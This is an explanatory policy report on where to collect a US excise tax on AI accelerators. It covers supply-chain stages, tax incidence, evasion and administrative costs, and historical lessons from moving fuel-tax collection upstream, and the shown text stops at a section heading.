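# Where in the chip supply chain to collect an excise tax on AI accelerators

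## What would a tax on AI accelerators be, and who handles the chips?

An excise is a tax on a particular good, which a government charges per unit or as a share of the good's price. Americans pay excises on petrol and cigarettes, which an explanation of the tax code from Marquette University Law School (2025) cites as taxes that regulate behaviour. An excise on AI accelerators would apply to processors built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's data centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units).

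An excise tax on AI accelerators could be a specific tax, which is a fixed sum per chip, or an ad valorem tax, which is a percentage of the price. The statute would also have to name a taxable event, the act that creates the tax liability, such as finishing the chip, selling it, importing it or putting it to use. The collection point is the stage of the supply chain at which the tax falls due. This is often the stage where the taxable event occurs, but duty suspension can separate the two. It lets registered firms hold or move a taxable good untaxed until they release it for use, so a tax that arises at the factory can fall due weeks later, when the chip leaves a warehouse.

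The firm legally liable for a tax, the firm that remits it and the firm that bears its cost can all be different. Suppose Congress sets a tax of $1,000 on the first sale of each accelerator. The statute makes the buyer, a company that builds servers, liable for the tax. It also requires the seller, the chip's designer, to add the $1,000 to its invoice, file the return and pay the Treasury, which makes the designer the remitter. The server company then raises its price to a cloud company by $800 per accelerator. The cloud company now bears $800 of the tax, the server company bears $200 and the designer bears none. Pass-through is the share of a tax that is added to the buyer's price, and in the sale to the cloud company it is 80%. Many excises make one firm both liable and remitter, but a statute cannot determine who bears the cost, because that depends on what each firm can charge.

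### From the designer to the data centre

*Compute and Antitrust* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by Haydn Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua, divides the supply chain for AI computing power into five steps: design, fabrication, assembly with testing and packaging, cloud computing, and the training of large models. For tax purposes, it helps to add server building and border crossing, since both produce paperwork that a tax could use. Training can be left out because the hardware has stopped changing hands by then.

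Several companies handle an Nvidia GPU on its way to a data centre in the United States. Nvidia is a designer, or "fabless" company, which means it designs and sells chips but has others make them. A foundry makes the chip on a silicon wafer to Nvidia's design. A packager joins the chip to its memory and tests the result. A server builder, which may be a contract manufacturer or a brand such as Dell, puts the finished accelerator into a server or a rack. The importer of record is the party legally responsible for the customs entry and the duty on it. The table shows who usually owns the chip and who bills whom, though contracts vary.

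| Step | Who owns the goods | Who invoices whom | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | No goods exist yet; the designer owns the design | Vendors of design software invoice the designer | Mostly the United States |
| Wafer fabrication | The foundry, until it delivers | The foundry invoices the designer | Mostly Taiwan |
| Memory supply | The memory maker, until it delivers | The memory maker invoices the designer | Mostly South Korea |
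| Packaging and test | Usually the designer, while the packager holds the parts | The packager invoices the designer | Mostly Taiwan |
| Server assembly | The server builder, once it has bought the accelerator | The designer invoices the server builder | Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere |
| Import | Seller or buyer, depending on the delivery terms | No new invoice; customs works from the invoice for the sale | US port of entry |
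| Installation | The cloud company or other data centre operator | The server builder invoices the operator | The United States |

The designer is the buyer or seller on every invoice in the first five rows. The Machine Behind AI, an online guide with no named author, describes designers as direct customers of the foundries, memory makers and packaging houses. A designer such as Nvidia therefore knows what each part cost and what the finished accelerator sold for, while the foundry knows only the price of its own work.

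Few firms design accelerators in volume. The research group Epoch AI names Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as the largest designers and attributes the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity to their chips. Its sales data now also cover Cambricon, a Chinese designer. Each firm's share is much less certain. The Machine Behind AI puts Nvidia's share of data centre accelerators between 80% and 92%. The range is wide partly because most designers do not disclose how many chips they sell, which means Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, and partly because some accelerators are never sold. Google, for example, runs TPUs of its own design in its own data centres, and those chips have no sale price.

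Companies that design their own chips seldom do it alone. The Machine Behind AI puts Broadcom's share of the business of helping them at about 70% and Marvell's at about 25%, while Enki AI's *Top 10 AI Chip and Memory Companies* puts Broadcom's at 60–80%. Neither source is strong, but both indicate that Broadcom has most of this business. A company that helps design a chip may also sell it. Epoch AI (2026) counts all TPUs as Google's property for now, but expects to revisit that because Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic.

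Fabrication is even more concentrated. The foundry prints the circuits onto a wafer, which is then cut into many dies, the individual pieces of silicon that go on to be packaged. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, took a record 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, and the ten largest foundries together took in $53.49 billion, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

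Those shares understate TSMC's share of accelerator production because they cover every kind of chip that foundries make, including phone processors and power controllers. TSMC makes the leading accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. In *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, an article on the same TrendForce ranking, 蘇 (2026) reports that processors for AI servers are keeping TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines full. Plants outside the United States fabricate 90% of advanced chips, according to Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026).

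Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that an accelerator needs. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Enki AI lists three suppliers: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. It describes SK Hynix as the leading supplier to Nvidia. More than one company may help make a stack, because the base die beneath it may come from a foundry. 蘇 attributes part of Samsung's growth in foundry revenue to orders for these base dies.

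The dies and memory become an accelerator only when they are packaged. The packager mounts them on a common base, connects them, seals the package and tests it, and some units fail. TSMC does much of this advanced packaging itself, while independent packagers such as ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States do other work. When one company both makes the wafers and packages the chips, the designer may receive a single bill for the finished part instead of separate bills for wafers and packaging.

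After testing, the designer sells the finished accelerator, often already mounted on a board with others. The buyers include server builders, both contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron and brands such as Dell and Supermicro. Server building involves more firms than any earlier stage. The builders sell the accelerator as part of a server or a whole rack, at a price that also covers ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. In some deals, the cloud company buys the accelerators itself and supplies them to the builder, which charges only for assembly and the other parts and never owns the chips.

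Most accelerators for American data centres enter the country inside servers. *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* puts US imports of large computers of the kind found in data centres above $235 billion a year at the 2025 pace, with computer parts adding more than $67 billion. The importer of record may be the server builder, the brand or the cloud company, depending on the delivery terms. The invoice and the goods may also go to different countries. Nvidia has told investors that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing for products that almost always ship elsewhere. In such cases, a tax based on invoices would place the sale in a country the chip never reached.

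Ownership of the installed machines is also concentrated, though less than fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google held the most, because of its TPUs. These companies spend enough to affect any revenue estimate. The Tax Foundation, a Washington research group that generally favours a neutral tax code, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few such companies will put $581 billion into capital projects in 2026, only part of it for data centres. The other 29% of capacity would be harder for a tax authority to deal with, because it belongs to an unknown number of smaller cloud firms, AI developers, governments and universities in many countries. Chips are also installed some time after delivery, so a tax on installed chips would fall due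 later than a tax on sold ones.

When Google designs a TPU and then uses it, wafers, memory and services are bought along the supply chain, but there may be no sale of a finished accelerator to an independent buyer. A specific tax would require only a count of the chips, while an ad valorem tax would require a constructive price, which the law assigns when there is no arm's-length sale to tax.

### Tax proposals in December 2026

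No federal bill on record in December 2026 taxes accelerators at manufacture. The fullest catalogue of options, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in October, includes only two chip taxes: a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Data centre operators, importers and exporters would pay them. It lists no excise on the designer, the foundry or the packager. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel 2026), an August survey of the main options before Congress, has no chip excise either, though it does not aim to be complete.

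Current proposals would apply the tax further downstream, nearer to the final use of the good. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, would tax tokens, the small units of data that AI models process. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and would rise if unemployment went higher.

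Electricity is another base. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise on data centres' energy use in a *Time* essay in May, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, H.R. 10102, contains a version of the idea and would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas estimates that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, which implies a base of 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden would tax data centre operators' gross receipts and released draft text on 23 October.

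Some proposals are called excises or relate to hardware but would not tax chips. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would impose an "excise tax on systemically important AI activity" (Office of Senator Sanders, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*), but the tax would be a one-time levy of 50% on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. A separate Sanders report recommends excises on automating technology, according to the Tax Foundation. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054 would curb the immediate tax deduction that companies take for data centre equipment, which would raise the after-tax cost of an accelerator without a new tax on it. On 20 November, President Trump floated a tax on American companies that build data centres overseas (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*).

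The closest existing charges on the chips themselves apply at the border: the 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that Trump ordered in January 2026, and a 15% fee on sales of specific AI chips to China. *The Case for Taxing AI*, a 2025 opinion piece from Kritik Bakis, presents the fee as a working model of a tax on AI's inputs, though the fee is technically an export control.

A chip tax is appealing partly because the other tax bases are harder to define or measure. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that AI companies define tokens differently, that two models may split the same prompt into different numbers of them, and that Congress would be taxing a measure the taxpayers control. Casar's bill avoids some of these problems by taxing the value of tokens instead of their number, but someone must then establish that value. Utilities already meter electricity, but Faivre and Cen (2026) note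 in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that it is hard to separate the power used for AI from a building's other power use, and Wamhoff and colleagues add that utilities do not monitor on-site generators. Governments abroad have also struggled with definitions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Chips are easier to count because they are physical objects. Belfield and Hua made a similar point about competition law in 2022, arguing that regulators can detect and count computing hardware more easily than data or talent.

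Unlike most other AI legislation, a tax bill could avoid the Senate filibuster. Faivre and Cen observe that Congress can pass major fiscal measures by simple majority through budget reconciliation. Republicans disagree about taxing AI. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that a tax would slow AI down or send it elsewhere, while Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

### Is computing hardware a good thing to tax?

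Many economists would leave hardware untaxed, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make the most careful case for this in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They class computing hardware as reproducible capital, which firms build only when they expect at least a normal return, so a tax that cuts into that return would "discourage investment in AI infrastructure". The argument rests on a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government needing revenue should tax final consumption and leave production undistorted. Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the tax would make drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection more expensive, and the Cato Institute (2026) adds that the extra cost accumulates as goods pass through further stages of production. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, ITIF expects investment to move abroad. Korinek and Lockwood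 do allow that a compute tax could help steer innovation towards tools that complement workers, at least while labour keeps much of its value, and that it may become a main source of revenue in a distant economy where AI systems absorb resources for their own ends. They also make an exception for rents, which are returns above what is needed to induce the investment, such as monopoly profits. If the producers of computing hardware earn rents, taxing them raises money without discouraging investment. Nvidia is the most obvious candidate for such a tax. But an excise is an imprecise way to tax rents, because it falls on every chip, including those of a rival that earns only a normal return, and a designer with market power can still pass some of it on to buyers.

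## When does it matter which firm pays the tax authority?

A designer's ability to pass on a tax depends on its customers and rivals. In the standard textbook model, prices and burdens are the same whether the designer or the customer sends the money to the tax authority, a result economists call the invariance of tax incidence. Faivre and Cen advise governments choosing a taxpayer along the AI supply chain to consider who should bear the burden, how easily they can administer the tax, and what incentives it creates. If invariance held exactly, the choice between designer and customer would affect only the second of these, ease of administration.

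### The textbook result

Suppose many small designers sell identical accelerators to many server builders. Let P be the price in thousands of dollars. Each year the builders want to buy 400 − 10P thousand chips, and the designers want to sell 5P − 50 thousand. These quantities are equal at a price of $30,000, where 100,000 chips are sold. Congress then introduces a tax of $3,000 per chip.

| | No tax | Designer remits | Server builder remits |
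|---|---|---|---|
| Price on the invoice | $30,000 | $31,000 | $28,000 |
| Builder's total cost per chip | $30,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| Amount the designer keeps | $30,000 | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Chips sold per year | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Tax revenue | None | $270 million | $270 million |

When the designer remits the tax, it keeps the invoice price less $3,000, so supply equals demand where 400 − 10P = 5(P − 3) − 50, which gives an invoice price of $31,000. When the builder remits the tax, it counts the $3,000 on top of the invoice price when deciding how many chips to buy, and the invoice price is $28,000. In both cases the builder bears $1,000 of the tax and the designer bears $2,000.

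How buyers and sellers split the tax depends on how strongly each side responds to price. *Statutory Incidence of Ad Valorem Taxes* (Poensgen and Rodrian, 2025) gives the usual formula for the buyers' share of a small tax, εS / (εS − εD), where εS is the percentage change in supply when the price rises by 1% and εD is the percentage change in demand, which is negative. The formula does not depend on which firm remits the tax. In the example, εS is 1.5 and εD is −3, so buyers bear a third of the tax.

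Poensgen and Rodrian show that who remits the tax matters more when the tax is ad valorem. A seller remitting a 10% tax owes 10% of a price that includes the tax, while a buyer owes 10% of a price that excludes it. With the supply and demand above, the tax is about $3,100 per chip if the seller remits it and about $2,810 if the buyer does, so sales fall slightly less when the buyer remits. Congress can make the two equivalent by setting the buyer's rate at τ/(1 − τ), where τ is the seller's rate. A 10% rate for the seller is then equivalent to an 11.1% rate for the buyer. A statute therefore has to define whether the taxed price includes the tax.

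The result also depends on assumptions that textbooks often leave unstated. In their discussion draft *Of Coase, Calabresi, and Optimal Tax Policy*, Logue and Slemrod list the assumptions that there are many small buyers and sellers, free entry, perfect information and enough time for prices to settle. Compliance and enforcement costs must also be zero, or the same whichever firm pays the tax authority. Poensgen and Rodrian add that the result can fail when prices are slow to move, when one side has more bargaining power, or when buyers overlook a tax that isn't included in the posted price.

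Buyers are unlikely to overlook a tax on accelerators. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), who study where to collect a carbon tax, doubt that electric utilities and industrial energy users would overlook one, and companies that order accelerators by the thousand should be at least as careful. The assumptions about competition and collection costs are much less accurate.

### Evasion and the cost of each remitter

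Slemrod (2008), in *Does It Matter Who Writes the Check to the Government?*, argues that it matters which firm remits a tax wherever firms can avoid or evade it, as they can in every real tax system. The choice of firm can change the cost of administering the tax. It can also change the opportunities for evasion, which affect how much firms want to buy and sell. American diesel taxes provide a real-world test, and pass-through to pump prices rose when states moved collection upstream.

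Logue and Slemrod use a tax on house painters to show how evasion changes who bears a tax. Half the painters pay the tax in full, and the other half pay nothing and are never caught. Because only half the painters need a higher price to cover the tax, the supply curve shifts up by half the tax. If supply and demand respond equally to price, the price rises by a quarter of the tax. Honest painters bear the other three quarters, while evaders gain because they charge the higher price and pay no tax. A tax on server builders could have the same effect if some of them hid accelerators from the tax authority and undercut the rest.

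A remitter may also fail to pay because it has no money. Logue and Slemrod conclude that the government should usually collect from the larger and wealthier party to a sale. That firm is more likely to have assets that the government can seize, and it spreads the cost of learning the rules and filing returns over more tax. The government can also audit one large firm more cheaply than many small ones. A large firm may care more about its reputation, and it has more employees who could report a fraud. However, its managers may take risks that its shareholders would not want.

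Logue and Slemrod would not always let firms use contracts to transfer the duty to remit the tax. If a designer could assign its duty to a new reseller with no assets, the reseller could go bankrupt without paying the Treasury, and the two companies could share the savings. Logue and Slemrod aim to minimise the sum of the firms' compliance costs, the government's enforcement costs and the harm from lost sales. Some evasion will remain even under the best policy, because the last cases cost more to catch than they are worth.

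*Tax policy and the missing middle* (Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson, 2011) models part of this reasoning. In the model, each taxed firm costs the government a fixed amount, whatever its size. Auditing a large firm may take more work than auditing a small one, but the work is unlikely to grow in proportion to output. The government can tax each unit of output, charge each firm a flat fee, and exempt firms whose output falls below a threshold. New firms enter until expected profits fall to zero.

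If the government taxes every firm in the industry, the best flat fee equals A, because a new firm would otherwise ignore the cost that its arrival imposes on the tax authority. The fee raises the output at which a firm breaks even, so the industry has fewer and larger firms. It also minimises each firm's average cost of production and tax administration combined. The government raises the rest of its revenue from the tax on output, with higher rates on goods for which demand responds less to price. It should leave an industry untaxed if A is high enough. The fee is unnecessary when firms bear the fixed cost themselves, as they do with their own paperwork, because they already take it into account.

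An exemption for small firms can save more in administration than it loses in revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that collecting the tax from each designer costs the government $1 million a year and that the tax is $3,000 per chip. The government then loses money by taxing any designer that sells fewer than 334 chips a year. The best threshold would differ from 334, because some firms just above it would cut output to escape the tax. This leaves a gap between small exempt firms and large taxed ones, which Dharmapala and colleagues call the "missing middle". They cite evidence from Japan, which introduced a value-added tax in 1989, after which firms clustered just below the 500 million yen limit for preferential treatment.

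In Dharmapala and colleagues' model, firms cannot split up for tax purposes. A chip company could easily create several affiliates, so an exemption would have to count related companies together. The model also compares firms in the same industry, so applying it to successive stages of a supply chain means extending it. If the fixed cost per firm is similar at every stage and each stage covers the same chips, the government spends least by collecting at the stage with the fewest firms. Tax systems already depend heavily on a few large remitters. Dharmapala and colleagues cite a report that 0.1% of business taxpayers in Argentina send in 49% of revenue, and 0.4% in Kenya send in 61%.

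### How few taxpayers would a carbon tax need?

Under invariance, prices are the same whichever firm remits a tax. If that holds, the government can collect the tax at the stage that gives the widest coverage at the lowest cost. Metcalf and Weisbach apply this principle to fossil fuels in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*. Using counts from 2006 to 2008, they estimate that a US tax could cover about 80% of greenhouse gas emissions with fewer than 3,000 taxpayers, and almost 90% at a modest additional cost.

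| Fuel | Possible remitters upstream | Possible remitters further downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 146 refineries | Owners of 247 million vehicles, and other fuel users |
| Coal | 1,438 mines | Operators of 1,470 coal-fired generating units, and industrial users |
| Natural gas | The 500 largest well operators, with over 93% of production | 530 large processing plants |

Moving the tax upstream reduces the number of taxpayers most for oil. For coal, the number is almost the same at the mine and the power plant, and Metcalf and Weisbach choose the mine partly because it also releases methane, which the same taxpayer could report. For gas, they consider either stage sensible. Taxing processing plants would cover gas from small wells, but some gas enters the pipelines without processing. They cite an estimate that processors and importers together account for only 70% of the gas sector's emissions,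 so the tax would also need to cover producers that bypass the plants. A U.S. Treasury analysis, *Treasury OTA Report Says Carbon Tax Would Allow for 'Tax Swap'*, likewise finds that an excise at a few distinct points could cover essentially all emissions from burning fossil fuels.

A coal mine can pay a carbon tax without knowing who will burn the coal, because a tonne of a given coal releases the same amount of carbon wherever it is burned. Chips are only partly similar, because a foundry's wafer may hold accelerators or phone processors, and the tax authority would have to find out which. Metcalf and Weisbach's carbon tax also needs an exception for carbon that never reaches the air, such as the carbon in tar. The equivalent for chips would be a refund for dies that never become working accelerators.

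### Net revenue at a collection point

A simple formula combines the number of remitters with the other things that change along the chain:

**Net revenue = t × V × Q × (1 − L) − c × n**

Here t is the tax rate, V is the taxed value of each unit, and Q is the number of units on which firms owe tax. L is leakage, the share of the tax that the government loses to evasion, avoidance and gaps in the law. The government spends c on each of the n remitters. For a specific tax, a fixed sum per chip replaces t × V.

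Suppose firms owe $3,000 on each of one million accelerators, or $3 billion in total, and the government spends $1 million a year on administration for each firm that remits the tax. If ten designers remit and 1% of the tax goes uncollected, the government nets $2.96 billion. If 200 server builders remit and 5% goes uncollected, it nets $2.65 billion. Of the $310 million difference, $190 million is the cost of administering more remitters and $120 million is uncollected tax. These rates and costs are invented, and the split depends on them. If administration cost only $100,000 a year per remitter, the additional remitters would cost $19 million and uncollected tax would account for most of the difference. Having fewer remitters lowers administrative costs in either case, and it also increases revenue if it makes evasion easier to detect.

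The formula measures money for the Treasury, so it omits firms' compliance costs and the harm from lost sales. Q also depends on the tax, because buyers order fewer chips when the tax raises prices.

### An example accelerator

The taxed value, V, rises steeply as a chip moves along the chain. For example, Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the two logic dies in the B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, cost $900, the high-bandwidth memory $2,900 and advanced packaging $1,100. Packages that fail their tests add about $1,000, because the packager cannot recover the dies and memory inside them. Power-delivery parts, the circuit board and final assembly add the remaining $500 or so.

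The selling price is less certain. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a Blackwell GPU, then clarified that pricing would vary because Nvidia would not sell just the chip. The example accelerator sells for $30,000, the bottom of that range. Its build cost is rounded down to $6,000, which matches an estimate Tom's Hardware attributes to an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James.

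The best available figure for estimating a server's price is the share of its value that comes from semiconductors. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief funded by a technology trade association, estimates that share at up to 87% for AI servers. This includes ordinary processors and memory, so the accelerators alone must account for less. A server with accelerators priced at $30,000 each must therefore cost at least about $34,500 per accelerator.

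A 10% tax on the designer's sale raises $3,000. The table shows the tax rate needed to raise the same amount from each of the other taxed values, assuming prices stay the same.

| What the government taxes | Value per accelerator | Rate needed to raise $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $900 | 333% |
| Packaging service | $1,100 | 273% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 103% |
| Whole build cost | $6,000 | 50% |
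| Designer's sale | $30,000 | 10% |
| Server | At least $34,500 | At most 8.7% |

These rates are sensitive to the estimates of price and build cost. At a selling price of $40,000, the designer's rate would be 7.5%, and at the unrounded build cost of $6,400, the rate on the whole build would be 47%. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000, that 40–70% of the dies on it work, and that memory costs $14–17 per gigabyte. It estimates the cost of packaging from TSMC's revenue because it has no quoted price. Nvidia also sells most Blackwell chips on boards or in larger systems, probably at lower margins, so the price of a bare accelerator is partly hypothetical.

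The definition of price matters much more when the tax rate is high. A 333% tax on the foundry's sale would add about $57,000 to the cost of a $17,000 wafer. If the foundry and the designer moved $100 from the price of the dies to a separate fee for engineering services, they would save $333 in tax. Under a 10% tax on the designer's sale, moving $100 from the price of the accelerator to a software licence would save $10.

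Each component's share of spending on AI chips changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. If Congress had fixed a tax rate on packaging in 2024, the tax would have shrunk relative to the cost of the chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, so a worldwide 10% tax on every component would have raised only about $5.2 billion.

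A specific tax would avoid these problems with price, but it would have to allow for waste. Epoch AI assumes that between 65% and 95% of B200 packages pass their tests. If 80% pass, the packager uses 2.5 dies for each working accelerator, so a tax of $1,200 per die raises $3,000 per accelerator. The same tax raises about $2,530 per accelerator if 95% pass, and $3,690 if 65% pass. A new product that is still hard to package would bear more tax than a mature one, unless the government refunded the tax on scrapped dies.

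Tax collected upstream also falls due earlier. Epoch AI assumes that a foundry finishes the wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. Some chips remain unsold for much longer. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 accelerators at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once exports were approved. With a tax of $3,000 per chip at manufacture, Nvidia would have had $2.1 billion tied up in tax on that stock. Duty suspension could postpone the payment until Nvidia released the chips.

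### Tax on tax

If the government taxes more than one stage, each later tax applies to a price that already contains the earlier ones. This is called cascading. Suppose a 10% tax applies to the parts, the accelerator and the server, and every firm passes its tax on dollar for dollar. The parts cost $6,000 and carry $600 of tax. That raises the price of the accelerator from $30,000 to $30,600, and the tax on it is $3,060. The server builder adds other equipment worth $4,500, which brings the server's price to $38,160, and owes $3,816. The three taxes total $7,476, including $426 of tax on earlier tax. The server would cost $34,500 without them, so the effective rate is almost 22%.

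Cascading also rewards companies for performing several steps themselves. A company that designed accelerators, built them into its own servers and ran the servers in its own data centres could avoid two of the three taxable sales, so its hardware would carry less tax than identical hardware from separate firms. The government can prevent this by taxing only one stage, or by giving each firm a credit for tax paid earlier in the chain, as European value-added taxes do.

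How much of a multi-stage tax reaches the final buyer depends partly on competition near the end of the chain. Cont and Fernández Felices (2017), in *Multi-stage taxation by subnational governments*, model provinces that can tax both producers' sales to retailers and retailers' sales to the public, and stress that competition among retailers has an important effect on tax shifting. In the chip supply chain, server builders are in the retailers' position.

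### Market power at both stages

A 10% tax on a $30,000 price and a 50% tax on a $6,000 price raise the same amount only while prices stay the same. Nvidia and its main suppliers all have some power over their prices, and may change them differently under the two taxes. *Indirect Taxation in Vertical Oligopoly* (Peitz and Reisinger, 2014) analyses an industry in which a few firms supply a few others, and new firms can enter at both stages. It finds that a specific tax (a fixed amount per unit) has the same effect at either stage, but that an ad valorem tax (a percentage of the price) is typically more efficient downstream. It also concludes that a government should raise revenue from such an industry only through ad valorem taxes.

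A simpler case, with one powerful designer and suppliers whose own prices do not change, shows why an ad valorem tax can do less harm when collected downstream. If the designer's price is P, its cost per chip is C and the tax rate is τ, its profit per chip is (1 − τ)P − C, which equals (1 − τ) × [P − C/(1 − τ)]. The designer therefore chooses the same price as an untaxed firm with a cost of C/(1 − τ), and gives up a share τ of that firm's profit. With a cost of $6,000 and a tax rate of 10%, the designer sets its price as if its cost had risen to $6,667, whereas a 50% tax on the parts raises its cost to $9,000.

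The table assumes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, and that $30,000 is the designer's most profitable price without a tax.

| | No tax | 10% tax on the designer's sale | 50% tax on the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on which the designer bases its price | $6,000 | $6,667 | $9,000 |
| Price to the server builder | $30,000 | $30,333 | $31,500 |
| Sales, compared with no tax | 100% | 98.6% | 93.8% |
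| Tax per accelerator | None | $3,033 | $3,000 |

The tax on the designer's sale raises slightly more money than the 50% tax on parts and reduces sales much less, because it falls mainly on the designer's margin. A specific tax of $3,000 would have the same effect on price as the 50% tax on parts, at whichever stage the government collected it. The stage at which the government collects an ad valorem tax matters for Korinek and Lockwood's exception for rents. If the designer's high margin is a rent, an ad valorem tax on its sales captures part of it, while a tax on its inputs mostly raises its costs.

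In an earlier version of their work, Peitz and Reisinger (2009) separate the short run, in which the number of firms is fixed, from the long run, in which firms enter and leave. They find that upstream and downstream taxes are equivalent in the short run, but that ad valorem taxes are not equivalent in the long run. Taxes with the same effect on price can also raise different amounts of revenue. In the example above, if suppliers owed 10% of their own tax-inclusive price, the designer's cost would rise to $6,667 and the final price would again be $30,333. But that tax would collect only $667 per accelerator, compared with $3,033 from the tax on the designer.

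Peitz and Reisinger also find that market power upstream can push pass-through further above or below 100%. The chip supply chain has one dominant foundry and three memory makers, so a revenue forecast that treated the suppliers as competitive could be badly wrong about prices. These results are theoretical rather than measured in the chip industry, but they give Congress a reason to prefer a percentage of the designer's price to a fixed sum per chip. A percentage tax would be harder to administer, because the law would need constructive prices for the TPUs that Google keeps for itself.

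## What happened when fuel taxes were moved up the supply chain?

Between 1988 and 1994, Congress moved collection of the federal gasoline and diesel taxes from thousands of wholesalers and retailers to a smaller number of firms nearer the refinery, mainly to stop fraud. The reforms provide evidence on how leakage, the uncollected share of a tax, depends on where the tax is collected, although only the 1994 diesel reform clearly affected revenue.

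### From the refinery to the filling station

Fuel leaves a refinery in bulk by pipeline, ship or barge and travels to a terminal, a depot with large storage tanks. There, a loading system called the rack pumps it into tank trucks and rail cars. The trucks go to a wholesaler's storage or straight to a filling station. Peters (2002) described this route to the Senate in *Schemes, Scams, and Cons*, as head of the Federal Highway Administration. Traders can also buy and sell fuel several times while it stays in the same tank.

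When the gasoline tax began in 1932, refiners and importers paid it on their first sale. Independent wholesalers bought gasoline with the tax already in the price and had to wait to recover the money from customers. An oil company with its own distribution network owed no tax until it sold the gasoline to a dealer. Congress removed the wholesalers' disadvantage in 1959 by letting them register with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as "producers" and buy gasoline untaxed. In 1984 it gave the same right to chains of ten or more filling stations, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report to the Congress on Evasion of the Federal Gasoline Excise Tax* (1987). The arrangement worked like duty suspension, except that thousands of firms could use it and the IRS had no power to demand a bond from them.

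### Daisy chains

A registered wholesaler could sell untaxed gasoline to any other registered wholesaler. The tax was due only when a registered wholesaler sold to an unregistered buyer. Criminals exploited this rule with "daisy chains" of shell companies.

Suppose a refiner sells 10,000 gallons of gasoline to Company A, which is registered and pays no tax. A sells the gasoline on paper to B, and B sells it to C, both also registered. C then sells it to an unregistered distributor at a price that includes the federal tax of 9.1 cents a gallon, and keeps the $910 instead of sending it to the government. The truck drives directly from the terminal to the distributor, which has an invoice showing that it paid the tax. *Status of Efforts to Curb Motor Fuel Tax Evasion* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, calls a firm like C the "burn company". It might be no more than a post office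 box, with no assets and with officers who live abroad. By the time auditors trace the paper sales to C, motorists have used the gasoline and the company has disappeared.

The fraud grew after Congress raised the gasoline tax from 4 to 9 cents a gallon in 1983. A distributor or retailer working with a burn company could use part of the stolen tax to cut its prices, and honest competitors then had to choose between buying suspect fuel and losing customers. A witness who had run a distribution business with an organised crime family told a congressional hearing in 1986 that evading federal, state and local taxes brought in $8 million a week. The witness said the scheme would not have worked if the tax had been due at the refinery.

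The Treasury Department estimated that the federal government was losing about $250 million a year from a gasoline tax that raised $9 billion, with $100 million of the loss due to organised fraud. GAO later questioned the assumptions behind this estimate, and industry and government officials had put the loss above $1 billion. Audits recovered much less than any of these estimates. The IRS examined 2,411 gasoline tax returns for fiscal year 1986 and proposed $36 million in additional tax and penalties.

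The Treasury considered requiring wholesalers to post bonds, but concluded that this would do too little by itself, because a bond guarantees payment only after auditors have determined which company owes the tax. The Treasury preferred to shorten the chain, as several states had already done. Maine moved its diesel tax to wholesalers in 1983, and its diesel receipts rose by 38% in the first full year. Maryland did the same in 1985, and its receipts rose by 20%. These figures are not adjusted for changes in fuel sales, so better compliance may account for only part of the increases.

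### Gasoline in 1988

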